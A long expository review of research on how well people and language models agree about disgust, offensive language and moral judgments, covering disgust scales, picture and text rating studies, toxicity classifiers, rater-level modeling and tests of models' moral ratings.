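*Microbes, Mating, and Morality* (Tybur, Lieberman and Griskevicius, 2009) divides disgust into three kinds, and psychologists commonly use this division. Pathogen disgust keeps people away from sources of infection. Sexual disgust steers them away from partners and acts that would have reduced their ancestors' reproductive success, such as sex with close relatives. Moral disgust makes them avoid people who break social norms. The Three Domain Disgust Scale, a questionnaire based on this division, has seven items for each kind, such as stepping on dog poop (pathogen), bringing someone you just met home to have sex (sexual), and forging a signature (moral).

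An older scheme, by Paul Rozin and colleagues, puts corpses and wounds in a separate category because they supposedly remind people that humans are animals. Tybur and colleagues object that corpses and wounds are also sources of disease. They add that the developers of the original Disgust Scale dropped its moral items because people's answers to them didn't correlate with their answers to the rest.

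People seem to agree less about moral disgust than about pathogen disgust. In *Disgust and Contamination*, Skolnick and Dzokoto (2013) had 103 students in Ghana and 96 in the United States rate the pathogen and moral items from 0 to 6, leaving out the sexual items for cultural decorum. The standard deviation of students' average ratings was 1.07 in Ghana and 1.24 in the United States for the pathogen items, compared with 1.64 and 1.70 for the moral items.

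Much of the disagreement about moral items may be over whether to call wrongdoing disgusting at all. Skolnick and Dzokoto report the reliability of each seven-item scale. The Spearman-Brown formula converts this to a typical correlation between two items of about 0.6 to 0.7 for moral items and 0.3 to 0.5 for pathogen items. A student who finds forgery disgusting will therefore probably say the same about stealing from a neighbor. A model could learn whether a person calls wrongdoing disgusting from a few of their answers, but not from average ratings.

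### Shared triggers and local ones

Curtis, de Barra and Aunger (2011), in *Disgust as an adaptive system for disease avoidance behaviour*, list triggers that seem to be universal, including bodily wastes, sick people, spoiled food and certain animals, all of which can transmit disease. In an online survey, 38,845 people rated pictures of such things from 0 to 5. Regional averages ranged only from 3.77 to 3.94, while the standard deviation between individuals was 0.83. By these figures, region accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in how strongly people react overall, though ratings of particular pictures could still differ more between regions.

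Some of the variation between individuals is real rather than noise. *Why do people vary in disgust?* (Tybur, Çınar and colleagues, 2018) describes a study of Finnish twins in which the pathogen disgust scores of identical twins correlated at 0.49 and those of fraternal twins at 0.23. Identical twins could not be so alike if random error accounted for much more than half the variation. The study attributed half of the variation to genes and none to the environment that twins share, such as their parents' example.

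The same person's disgust also varies with the circumstances. The same review cites a study in which parents found their own baby's dirty diaper less disgusting than another baby's, even when they didn't know which was which. Any definition of "disgusting" that refers to normal conditions therefore has to specify details like whose baby it is.

Disgust at food varies greatly between cultures. Castro and Chambers (2019), in *Consumer Avoidance of Insect Containing Foods*, surveyed 630 people in each of 13 countries about food made with insects. The idea disgusted 77 percent of people in Japan, 68 percent in the United States and more than half in every other country except Mexico and Thailand. Even in Thailand, disgust depends on the insect, so a general rule that Thais like insects would be wrong. *All insects are equal, but some insects are more equal than others* cites a study of a Thai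 region where people enjoyed the local insects but were disgusted by mealworms, which they associated with spoiled food.

The students in Ghana and the United States also differed more on some kinds of disgust than on others. On the revised Disgust Scale, which runs from 0 to 4, their average ratings for core items such as vomit and maggots were close, at 2.60 in Ghana and 2.46 in the United States. For contamination items, such as toilet seats or chocolate shaped like dog feces, the averages were 2.35 in Ghana and 1.43 in the United States. Both groups were small, and each came from a single university.

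### Ratings of words and pictures

In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025) gave five language models rating tasks that people had already done. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Solar 10.7B. The items were English words from a standard list called ANEW and photographs from two collections, OASIS and NAPS. People had rated both the words and the photographs on pleasantness and arousal, meaning how stirring they were, but had rated only the words on happiness, anger, sadness, fear and disgust.

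GPT-4o's average ratings of words on five emotions, including disgust, correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.93, so disgust was about as predictable as the other four. The correlation for the arousal of words was only 0.79. Researchers published the human emotion ratings in 2007, so GPT-4o may have seen them in training.

That is much less likely for the ratings of NAPS photographs, which are available only on request. *Artificial intelligence can emulate human normative judgments on emotional visual scenes* (Romeo and Testolin, 2025) compared GPT-4o's ratings of these photographs with those of 124 people, mostly students from European countries. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement between sets of scores, was 0.85 for disgust. It was higher for happiness (0.90) and sadness (0.87), and lower for fear (0.74), anger (0.71) and surprise (0.67). GPT-4o tended to overestimate how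 strongly people would react, especially to the most upsetting pictures.

Newer models do somewhat better. In *Visual Affect Analysis*, Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues (2026) used photographs from NAPS and the older IAPS collection, along with LAI-GAI, a set of 480 AI-generated pictures designed to evoke particular emotions. The table gives the correlations between Gemini 3 Flash's ratings and the average human ratings.

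| Emotion | NAPS | IAPS | AI-generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Sadness | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Happiness or joy | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Fear | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Anger | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Surprise | 0.82 | 0.59 | not rated |

Nowicki and colleagues suggest that disgust and fear are easier to predict than surprise because their causes are visible in the picture, while surprise depends on what the viewer expected. They say the best model reaches over 98 percent of human agreement for disgust, measured by the correlation between two halves of the raters. That is roughly right for the AI-generated pictures, but not for IAPS. There, the two halves correlated at 0.97 and the best model, GPT-4.1, scored 0.88, which is 91 percent of human agreement. GPT-4.1 had also refused to rate 34 of the IAPS pictures, which were probably among the more intense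 ones.

These correlations may come more from recognizing which pictures are disgusting than from judging how disgusting they are. Disgust was the top-rated emotion for only 85 of the 504 NAPS pictures. Suppose those 85 had average disgust ratings of about 4.5 out of 7, with a standard deviation of 1, and the others about 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A model that only sorted the pictures into these two groups would have a correlation of 0.88 with the ratings.

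Careful selection of pictures can make the task even easier. *Disgust memory enhancement extends to more accurate memory* started with 362 pictures and discarded 147 because they evoked too little of the intended emotion or too much of another. That makes sense in a memory experiment, but testing a model only on the remaining pictures would leave out the ambiguous ones.

The DIRTI picture collection would be a harder test, since it has 240 disgusting pictures and only 60 neutral ones, but none of these three studies used it. Even with DIRTI, a single score may not show what kind of disgust a picture causes. *Effects of Core Disgust and Moral Disgust on Moral Judgment* used 12 DIRTI pictures of physically disgusting things, with an average disgust rating of 74 out of 100, and 12 of morally disgusting things, with an average of 73.

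Little of this research tries to predict what a particular person will find disgusting. Nowicki and colleagues gave two models a rater's age, gender and country, which made Gemma 3's predictions of disgust slightly worse. Demographic details similarly did little to improve predictions of beauty. Asking people how easily they are disgusted helps only a little. In *Disgust Propensity, Not Disgust Sensitivity, Shapes the Reactivity*, scores on two such questionnaire scales had correlations of 0.28 and 0.33 with people's disgust at DIRTI pictures, accounting for about 8 and 11 percent of the variation.

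### Disgust in text

Models do much worse with the disgust label in text. The best-known dataset is *GoEmotions* (2020), which has about 58,000 Reddit comments labeled with 27 emotions or as neutral. Its raters agreed most about emotions with telltale words, such as "thanks" for gratitude. *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (2021) reports that the original baseline, a fine-tuned BERT model, had an average F1 of 0.46 over all the labels, a result now mainly of historical interest. (F1 is high only if a model finds most examples of a label and raises few false alarms.)

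Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, tested GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two small open models on 2,000 of the comments. They had each model label each comment 40 times, then compared how often the label was "disgust" with the share of raters who had chosen it. The correlations were only about 0.24 to 0.29 for disgust, but 0.59 to 0.76 for gratitude.

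Three to five raters labeled each comment, so the human shares are noisy, but noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Even if two raters' labels correlated at 0.1, a perfect model would correlate with the average of four raters at about 0.55. Training on the raters' own labels helped, as it did with *New Yorker* captions. Across all the emotions, a small model trained on *GoEmotions* came much closer to the human distribution of answers than any of the four models not trained on it.

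People also often disagree about emotions in text. In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026) studied how three raters labeled 1,677 passages of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea* with eight emotions, including disgust. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.09 for trust to 0.28 for sadness. Some of this apparent disagreement comes from missing data, because one rater chose an emotion for only 184 passages.

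Overlap between emotions is another cause. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) gives an example in which one rater chose disgust, anger and anticipation for a passage, while another chose anger, anticipation and determination. Neither was necessarily mistaken. *MultiProSE* (2025), an Arabic dataset, leaves out disgust because it gets confused with anger. We would expect this confusion if people who write about disgust online are often condemning somebody's behavior.

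The correlation for disgust is around 0.9 for pictures and below 0.3 for Reddit comments. The models, raters and scoring methods all differ, so the gap doesn't measure how much harder one task is. But it shows that claiming models "understand disgust" means little unless one knows what the label recorded.

### Moral disgust and missing tests

There is little evidence about models and moral disgust. The closest study is *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?*, in which GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 judged acts that are taboo but harm nobody. Their judgments were similar to people's but slightly more lenient. How wrong the models rated an act depended on how bothersome they rated it, not how harmful, though being bothered is not quite the same as being disgusted. GPT-5 also frequently helped with these acts when asked, even though it judged them wrong, so its judgments alone would not be enough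 to predict its behavior.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that steering models toward disgust reliably made them condemn acts more strongly. Psychologists still debate how robust this effect is in people, and even a robust effect would not settle whether disgust is evidence that an act is wrong.

Nobody seems to have published language models' scores on the standard disgust questionnaires. Those scores might reveal little about what a model would do. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) compared models' scores on several moral scales with their behavior and found weak or negative correlations. A more useful test would have models predict how particular groups of people answer, such as the students in Ghana and the United States, and would score pathogen, sexual and moral items separately.

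Such a test could also show whether models know how disgust varies between cultures, which none of the picture studies measured. The nearest evidence is a study of morality, reported by Dolan (2026) in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, in which language models overestimated the moral concerns of Western countries and underestimated those of other cultures. A model with a similar bias about food might predict that everyone finds fried crickets disgusting, and this answer would probably count as correct if the only raters were European students.

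## Predicting what people find offensive

Websites have long used models to judge offensiveness, mainly to decide which comments to remove or send to a moderator. Researchers call such a model a toxicity classifier, using "toxicity" as a loose term for rude, abusive or hateful language. People often disagree about whether a comment is toxic, but a website has to either keep or remove it, so the decision will go against some people's judgment.

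### What a headline score hides

To build a toxicity classifier, developers collect comments and pay several people to label each one as toxic or not. They keep only the label that most raters chose and train a model to predict it from the text. They test the model on new comments, again treating the majority label as the right answer. A common measure is ROC AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best published score on a popular 1.8-million-comment dataset from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, was 0.95, which makes the problem look nearly solved.

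In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) showed how much this score depends on discarding the minority's labels. If six out of ten raters call a comment toxic, a classifier that does the same is scored as fully correct, even though the other four raters disagree. Gordon and colleagues wanted to know how often a classifier's verdict would match an individual rater's opinion. Some of the discarded labels were slips rather than real opinions, so the researchers estimated each rater's stable opinion, meaning the answer that rater would give most often if asked about the same comment many times.

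Jigsaw's dataset has about 100,000 labels from people who saw the same comment more than once. Suppose a rater departs from their stable opinion with probability p each time. Two answers will differ when exactly one of them is a departure, so the rate of self-contradiction is

r = 2p(1 − p), which gives p = (1 − √(1 − 2r))/2

Gordon and colleagues calculated this separately for comments with different levels of disagreement. When 55 to 60 percent of raters called a comment toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1 percent of the time, so p was about 0.18.

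The next step is to correct the vote for slips. If a share s of raters have the stable opinion that a comment is toxic, the expected share of "toxic" votes is v = s(1 − p) + (1 − s)p, so s = (v − p)/(1 − 2p). For a comment with six "toxic" votes out of ten, s is about 0.65. The correction only changes the split from 60–40 to about 65–35, so most of the disagreement about such a comment comes from differences in stable opinion.

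Finally, they recomputed the scores with individuals' stable opinions as the right answers, both for an imaginary classifier that always knows the majority label and for a real one with a popular design. In the table, precision is the share of "toxic" verdicts that were right, and recall is the share of "toxic" labels or opinions that the classifier matched.

| | Perfect majority predictor, majority labels | Same, individual opinions | Real classifier, majority labels | Same, individual opinions |
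|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROC AUC | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

The recall of 0.49 means that about half of the stable opinions that a comment was toxic came from people the majority outvoted. A better model of the majority would still miss these opinions. By ROC AUC, the real classifier was already about as good as the perfect majority predictor.

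Another way of estimating slips, which doesn't need repeated labels, gave 0.81 instead of 0.73. The perfect majority predictor gives only yes-or-no verdicts, while a model's ROC AUC can improve if it makes finer distinctions. A model that predicted what share of people would find each comment toxic could therefore score higher, although a website would still have to turn that share into a decision. The correction matters much less when people agree. A perfect majority predictor would match 99.7 percent of individual opinions about which meaning of a word a sentence uses, but only 63 percent of opinions about whether an article is credible.

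### The end of Perspective API

Many researchers used Jigsaw's Perspective API, a free online service that gives a text a toxicity score between 0 and 1, instead of training their own classifier. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close on December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to a replacement. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind.

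*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied the service. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of them and to filter training text in 29. Its scores were easy to misread, since a score of 0.8 did not mean that 80 percent of people would find the text toxic, or that the text was particularly severe. The service also gave the same words the same score regardless of who wrote them or whom they were about, so it often flagged slurs that members of a group were using among themselves.

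Jigsaw sometimes retrained the model without telling users, which could change research results. When one team rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number of prompts rated toxic fell by 49 percent. After December, nobody will be able to use the service to check an old result or score new text, but Hartmann and colleagues have published scores for 5.9 million texts so that others can still study its behavior.

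### Who disagrees, and about what

People very often disagree about what is toxic. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) reports some form of disagreement on 85 percent of comments and links people's judgments to their own experience of harassment.

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) examined which attitudes are related to how offensive people find a post. In the study, 641 people in the United States rated 15 posts and answered questions about their beliefs. Five posts were hostile to Black people without swearing, five contained swearing that was not aimed at any group, and five were in African American English. The table gives the correlations between people's attitudes and how offensive they found the first two sets of posts.

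| Rater's attitude | Anti-Black posts | Posts with swearing |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | not significant |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | not significant |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | 0.17 |
| Traditional values | −0.21 | 0.25 |
| Belief in "correct" English | −0.15 | 0.11 |

Conservatives were less offended than liberals by anti-Black posts but more offended by swearing. In a second study, with 571 posts, conservatives also found posts in African American English more offensive than liberals did.

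Attitudes predicted the ratings much better than race did. Scores for racist beliefs accounted for about 26 percent of the variation in people's average ratings of the anti-Black posts. Black raters found these posts slightly more offensive than white raters did, at 3.85 against 3.59 out of 5, but race accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation. (Black people were 13 percent of the sample, which limits how much variation race could explain.) This fits Sorensen's results on values and demographic groups.

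*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of work on disagreement between raters, cites a 2024 cross-country study by Davani and colleagues, which found that moral values influenced judgments of offensiveness more than geography or culture did. If so, a classifier that adjusts only for a user's country will miss many important differences in what people find offensive.

A classifier trained on majority labels can also match one group's judgments more closely than another's, even if nobody intended it to. Sap and colleagues compared Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts with people's ratings of how racist the posts were. The correlation was 0.29 for raters with more racist beliefs and 0.17 for the others. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

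MD-Agreement, a dataset researchers often use to study disagreement, gives a better idea of which texts divide people. Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues built it for *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) by collecting five labels for each of 10,753 tweets about Covid-19, the 2020 US election and Black Lives Matter. All five raters agreed on only 42 percent of the tweets, and they split three to two on 28 percent.

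These figures exaggerate how much people disagree about ordinary tweets, because Leonardelli and colleagues deliberately included many that they expected to be difficult. They estimated that raters would be unanimous on 68.5 percent of the 400,000 tweets from which they drew their sample, but most of that agreement would be about inoffensive tweets. They also estimated that most raters would call about 11 percent of the 400,000 offensive, and that raters would be unanimous on only 30 percent of those, compared with 74 percent of the rest.

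Classifiers did worst on tweets that people disagreed about. On test sets with equal numbers of offensive and inoffensive tweets, Leonardelli and colleagues' best classifier had an F1 of 0.86 when raters were unanimous, 0.77 when one of the five dissented, and 0.57 when they split three to two. Guessing would give about 0.5. In OffensEval, an earlier competition, most teams had scored above 0.90. When Leonardelli and colleagues had part of its test set relabeled, raters were unanimous on 76 percent of the tweets. This high level of agreement probably explains much of the teams' success.

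### Three reasons for disagreement

People may disagree because the text is unclear. One tweet that divided the raters was "Should a thrown this clowns bike off the bridge!" Without the rest of the conversation, a rater can't tell whether this is a threat, a joke between friends or a comment on a film. Rhetorical questions and anger without a clear target, such as "Amen! Enough of this crap!", also divided the raters.

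Even when the meaning is clear, people may have different thresholds for offense. Two people could rank a hundred insults in the same order, from mildest to worst, but disagree about where offensiveness begins. Everything that offends the more tolerant person would then also offend the stricter one.

That pattern doesn't hold when people have different views of what is offensive. Someone who objects to swearing but not to a politely worded racist remark will rank the two differently from someone with the opposite view, and no change of threshold will make their rankings match. Sap and colleagues' results for conservatives and liberals are a clear example.

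Each problem needs a different remedy. If a tweet is unclear, showing the model the whole conversation may help. If people have different thresholds for calling a text offensive, the model needs only one number per person to raise or lower its usual score. Differences in views are harder to handle, because the model has to learn which features of a text matter to each person.

It is hard to say how much disagreement comes from each source. According to Xu and Jurgens, one analysis of offensive language found that subjectivity was the main cause, ahead of ambiguity, missing information and careless labeling. But "subjectivity" covers both thresholds and views. Thresholds clearly matter, since adding a fixed correction for each rater can make a toxicity model's predictions for individuals far more accurate. Carelessness and changes of mind also contribute. In a study of four language tasks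 that Xu and Jurgens cite, raters gave inconsistent answers about 25 percent of the time.

### Modeling each rater

Perspectivist modeling keeps the labels that a majority vote throws away. The simplest kind gives each rater a separate output. A shared network turns the text into a list of features, h, and the model then predicts rater j's score as

score = bⱼ + wⱼ · h

where bⱼ is a number that reflects how readily this person calls things offensive, and wⱼ is a list of weights for what offends them. All the raters' labels help train the shared network, but only rater j's labels determine bⱼ and wⱼ. This works well with a few raters who have each labeled thousands of texts. It works poorly when each person has labeled about 20 texts, because 20 labels are far too few to set hundreds of weights.

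A more efficient alternative represents each person with a rater embedding, a short list of numbers that the model learns during training. A single network for all raters takes in the text's features and a rater's embedding and predicts that person's label. People who label texts in similar ways tend to get similar embeddings, so the model can use what it learns about one person to make predictions about another.

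In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) used this idea to let people choose whose opinions a classifier follows. Their dataset has 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. The model combines features of the comment, an embedding for the rater, and embeddings for the rater's demographic and political groups, such as gender, race and political affiliation. The group embeddings help when a rater has labeled few comments, while the rater embedding captures how that person differs from others in the group.

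The user then describes a jury, such as eight women and four men for a women's forum. The system randomly picks real raters who fit the description, predicts how each would score a new comment, and averages the 12 predictions. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition and reports the median result, which keeps a few bad predictions from deciding the outcome. It also reports how often the juries reached different verdicts. The composition can change with the topic, so a comment about religion could go to a jury with more religious members.

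The jury model's predictions for individual raters were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier that ignored who was rating. For average ratings, its error was 0.27, compared with 0.41. As with personal models of beauty, some of the gain for individuals may come from learning who gives high scores. A comparison with a model that adjusted only for each rater's threshold would have shown how much the jury model learned about what offends each person.

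Gordon and colleagues also asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. On average, the moderators chose 2.9 times as many non-white jurors as the dataset would have supplied by default, and 31.5 times as many non-binary ones. These juries changed the verdict on 14 percent of comments. The choice of raters therefore matters in practice, but the study doesn't show which choice is right. Someone could also use the method to pick a jury of people who see nothing wrong with racist remarks. People who use jury learning have to make this choice explicitly, while those who rely on a majority vote can make it without noticing.

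### Examples of a rater's labels, or a description

With a language model, developers can put some of a rater's past labels in the prompt and ask how that person would label a new text. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition, Learning with Disagreements, that tested this and other methods. Teams had to predict both the spread of answers to each item and each rater's answer. The previous edition, described in *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), included offensive language and had MD-Agreement among its datasets. The 2025 edition covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrases and logical inference, so it bears on offensiveness only indirectly.

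Sorensen and Yejin Choi won overall on both tasks. They fine-tuned a language model on datasets with a lot of disagreement, then gave it as many of a rater's labelled examples as would fit in the prompt. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the second-place system, which took a similar approach with ten examples per rater. Sorensen and Choi found that the examples helped a lot, while adding age, gender and other demographic details made almost no difference. Some smaller models benefited from demographic details, particularly nationality and ethnicity.

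Predicting individual raters' answers worked better for sarcasm than for irony. For sarcasm, which people rated from 1 to 6, always predicting the most common answer gave an average error of 24 percent of the scale, and the winners reduced this to 16 percent. For irony, a yes-or-no choice, the most common answer was wrong 31.6 percent of the time and the winners were wrong 28.9 percent of the time. No other team did significantly better than always predicting the most common answer. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that irony was difficult because the dataset had so many raters, but the sarcasm dataset had even more, with fewer labels from each. Sarcasm may have been easier because people use a six-point scale in consistently different ways, which a model can learn from a few examples.

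All the raters in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not show whether these systems can predict the answers of new people. A website would usually have to make predictions for users whose ratings it had never seen.

Describing a person to a model instead of showing it their labels has worked poorly so far. In *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025) had Llama 2, a model from 2023, label texts while playing the raters of two datasets. One dataset had 1,120 tweets about Brexit and immigration, labeled by three Muslims or immigrants and three researchers with a Western background. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.35 among these six people but 0.58 to 0.81 among the model's six characters, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed. The characters also matched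 the wrong people, with the labels from a male Muslim migrant character closest to those of two Western researchers.

Sarumi and colleagues' sample prompt may explain some of the poor match, because it is about whether a tweet expresses hate toward Brexit, not whether a tweet about Brexit is hate speech. But this would not explain why characters with different backgrounds agreed so much with one another.

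Muscato, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap*, tested four small open models on the same two datasets and MD-Agreement. Asking the models to consider several points of view improved their predictions of the combined label, but they did poorly at producing individual raters' labels. These models seem to capture what people generally find offensive, but little of how individuals differ.

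None of these studies tested the assistants of late 2026, which may be much better judges of offense. However, personal profiles gave poor results in research on beauty, which is a reason to doubt that descriptions would help much.

### Causing offense or breaking a norm

The word "offensive" can mean that a remark upsets people or that it breaks a norm about how to speak. A swear word in a comment about a late bus may break a newspaper's rules without upsetting any readers. People may also be hurt by a polite question about where they are "really" from, even if no written rule forbids it. Annotation instructions determine which meaning a dataset records, and so what a model trained on it learns to predict.

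Sap and colleagues asked people for their own perceptions without giving them a definition to apply. This approach, called descriptive annotation, comes closest to recording how people react. It allows raters to disagree, since two people who report different reactions can both be answering correctly.

A website that wants moderators to enforce one policy needs the opposite approach, with raters applying a written rule regardless of their own feelings. But raters still disagree when they have a rule. Gordon and colleagues' 2021 paper cites a study in which giving raters a definition of hate speech barely improved their agreement. It also describes the expert moderators of a popular Reddit forum, who disagreed about 29 percent of the posts they had removed.

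Many datasets mix the two approaches. For MD-Agreement, Leonardelli and colleagues asked, "Would you find the content of the messages offensive?", which is about the rater's own response. They then told raters to set aside their opinions and judge only the abusive content. They defined offensive language as hurtful or vulgar words used to insult or debase a person or group, which depends on what the writer was trying to do. A rater upset by an angry tweet with no target could reasonably answer yes to the question but no under the definition. Some of the three-to-two splits may therefore reflect different readings of the instructions.

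Leonardelli and colleagues discarded labels from people who too often disagreed with three expert linguists on tweets that the experts considered clear. This check removes careless workers, but it may also remove people with an unusual idea of what is offensive, so the remaining raters may agree with each other more than the public does.

Perspective's instructions had a similar problem. Jigsaw publicly defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. According to Hartmann and colleagues, raters could label a comment toxic if it met either condition. A rude comment that kept people arguing would therefore count as toxic for the raters but not under the public definition. Such comments are probably common, because in one experiment that Hartmann and colleagues cite, people spent less time on their social media feeds when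 toxic posts were removed.

These differences affect how well a high score shows that a model has learned values. A model that accurately predicts how raters will apply a rule has learned the rule, including any mistakes in it. If the rule counts all profanity as offensive, a rater who finds the comment about the late bus funny will still label it offensive, and the model will learn nothing about the rater's own reaction.

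## Predicting moral judgments

Most research on whether models can predict moral judgments works like the research on beauty, except that people rate how right or wrong an act is. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and concluded that this research mainly tests whether models match people on curated scenarios. The choice of scenarios can largely determine the result, since a model needs little moral understanding to tell a rescue from an assault.

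### Near-perfect correlations

*Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 scenarios with people's, on a scale from −4 (very immoral) to 4 (very moral). The scenarios came from five published papers and ranged from yelling at a server to saving someone from being hit by a car. GPT-3.5 was first given 16 other scenarios with their ratings, and its own ratings then had a correlation of 0.95 with the human averages.

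Dillion and colleagues had doubted that language models could predict moral judgments. They suggested that these judgments may be unusually easy to predict because they depend heavily on a few obvious features, such as whether someone acted intentionally, caused damage or hurt a vulnerable victim. GPT-3.5 did worse when intuitions conflicted. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

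A high correlation also doesn't mean that the ratings match. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study led by Matthew Grizzard that compared two OpenAI models' ratings of 60 situations with those of 940 people. The correlation was again high, but the ratings clearly differed for 52 of the 60. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did and bad acts as worse, and they used little of the scale.

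Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, collected new ratings for 30 of the 464 scenarios. Four models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99. However, all 30 scenarios were easy to classify as good or bad. The 16 good acts averaged between 2.4 and 3.4, and the 14 bad acts between −2.0 and −3.5, so a model that gave every good act one score and every bad act another would also have a correlation of 0.99.

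One of the four, GPT-4o-mini, did little more than that. Its ratings correlated with people's at about −0.1 among the good acts alone and about 0.56 among the bad acts. Both figures are rough because the groups are small and have narrow ranges. The full set of 464 is more varied, and GPT-3.5 may have distinguished degrees of wrongness better there.

### Rewording the scenarios

Schröder and colleagues then made a small change to each scenario that altered its meaning. In one, a person worked on a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners, and the new version changed "wrongfully" to "rightfully". People's average rating fell from 2.60 to −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini's fell only from 3.86 to 3.81. In another, a person set traps to kill stray cats, and the new version replaced the cats with rats. People's average rose from −2.78 to 1.24. GPT-4o-mini's rating also rose, from −3.96 to −1.59,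 but still indicated disapproval. People's average switched between approval and disapproval in eight of the 30 pairs, while GPT-4o-mini's rating did not switch in any.

| Model | Correlation with people, original scenarios | Correlation with people, reworded scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 |

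People's ratings of the original scenarios correlated at 0.54 with their ratings of the reworded ones. GPT-4o-mini therefore predicted people's ratings of the reworded scenarios no better than their ratings of the originals did. Centaur is a version of Llama trained on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. That training made no clear difference here, although training on the audience's own votes had helped a lot with *New Yorker* captions.

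Noise in the human ratings can't explain the lower correlations. The published averages and standard deviations imply that two people's ratings should correlate at about 0.77 for the original scenarios and only 0.24 for the reworded ones, so people disagreed much more about the reworded scenarios. But about 187 people rated each version, so the reworded averages still have a reliability of 0.98, and a perfect model of the average response would correlate with them at 0.99. The same model would correlate with one person's ratings of the reworded scenarios at only about 0.49, compared with 0.88 for the original scenarios.

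Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, replied that many of the reworded scenarios made no sense. In one, somebody rescues a tree from an injured kitten, and in another, somebody closes an elevator door before an elderly mosquito can get in. They wrote 72 rewordings of their own, which varied morally relevant details such as how much harm an act did and whether it was intentional. They had 727 Americans rate these rewordings and 72 original scenarios, and tested four models, including GPT-5. The models matched people better on scenarios that people found clear, and could estimate which scenarios would confuse people.

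The objection is fair for the mosquito scenario but not for the prisoner and rat scenarios, which are easy to understand. Removing a badly written scenario that leaves people unsure what happened makes the test fairer. But people can understand exactly what happened and still disagree about whether it was wrong. The campaign for rightfully convicted prisoners had the largest standard deviation of the 60 scenarios, 2.93 points on a scale from −4 to 4. A test that leaves out scenarios like this one will make models look better at predicting moral judgments than they are.

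All four models in the rewording study were small or already old in 2025, and larger models are generally less sensitive to superficial changes in wording. The best models of late 2026 probably notice the difference between "wrongfully" and "rightfully". The study is better evidence that models could pass the original test while missing such differences.

### The same verdict on different grounds

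A model can also give the same verdict as people but a different reason for it. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) selected 500 questions from ETHICS, a widely used collection of short moral questions. Each has two possible answers, such as "reasonable" or "unreasonable" for an excuse. Three people from a pool of five answered each question. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority on 88 to 89 percent of the questions.

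Any two of the human raters agreed 88.1 percent of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.755. The models' score looks the same, but it measures agreement with a majority, which is usually easier to match than a single person. For two raters out of three to agree that often, the three must have split two to one on about 18 percent of items. Each rater then matched the majority about 94 percent of the time, partly because the rater's own vote counted toward it. The models had no vote. Depending on how they answered the split items, they probably agreed with a single rater 85 to 89 percent of the time, about as often as another rater would. (The kappas of about 0.85 between the models and the majority are not comparable with the raters' 0.755. For two-way choices like these, 89 percent agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.77.)

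Machidon and colleagues compared the reasons given by people and models by having both choose from the same fixed lists. Respondents, human or model, that judged an everyday act wrong had to pick one or more of ten principles, including harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping, justice, gratitude and respect. For questions about excuses, they also classified the excuse as irrelevant to the duty, morally right, morally wrong, or showing that the duty was impossible to fulfil. For questions about justice, they indicated whether someone deserved the treatment or whether it was impartial. The comparison left out the items on overall welfare and character traits, where the explanations were free text.

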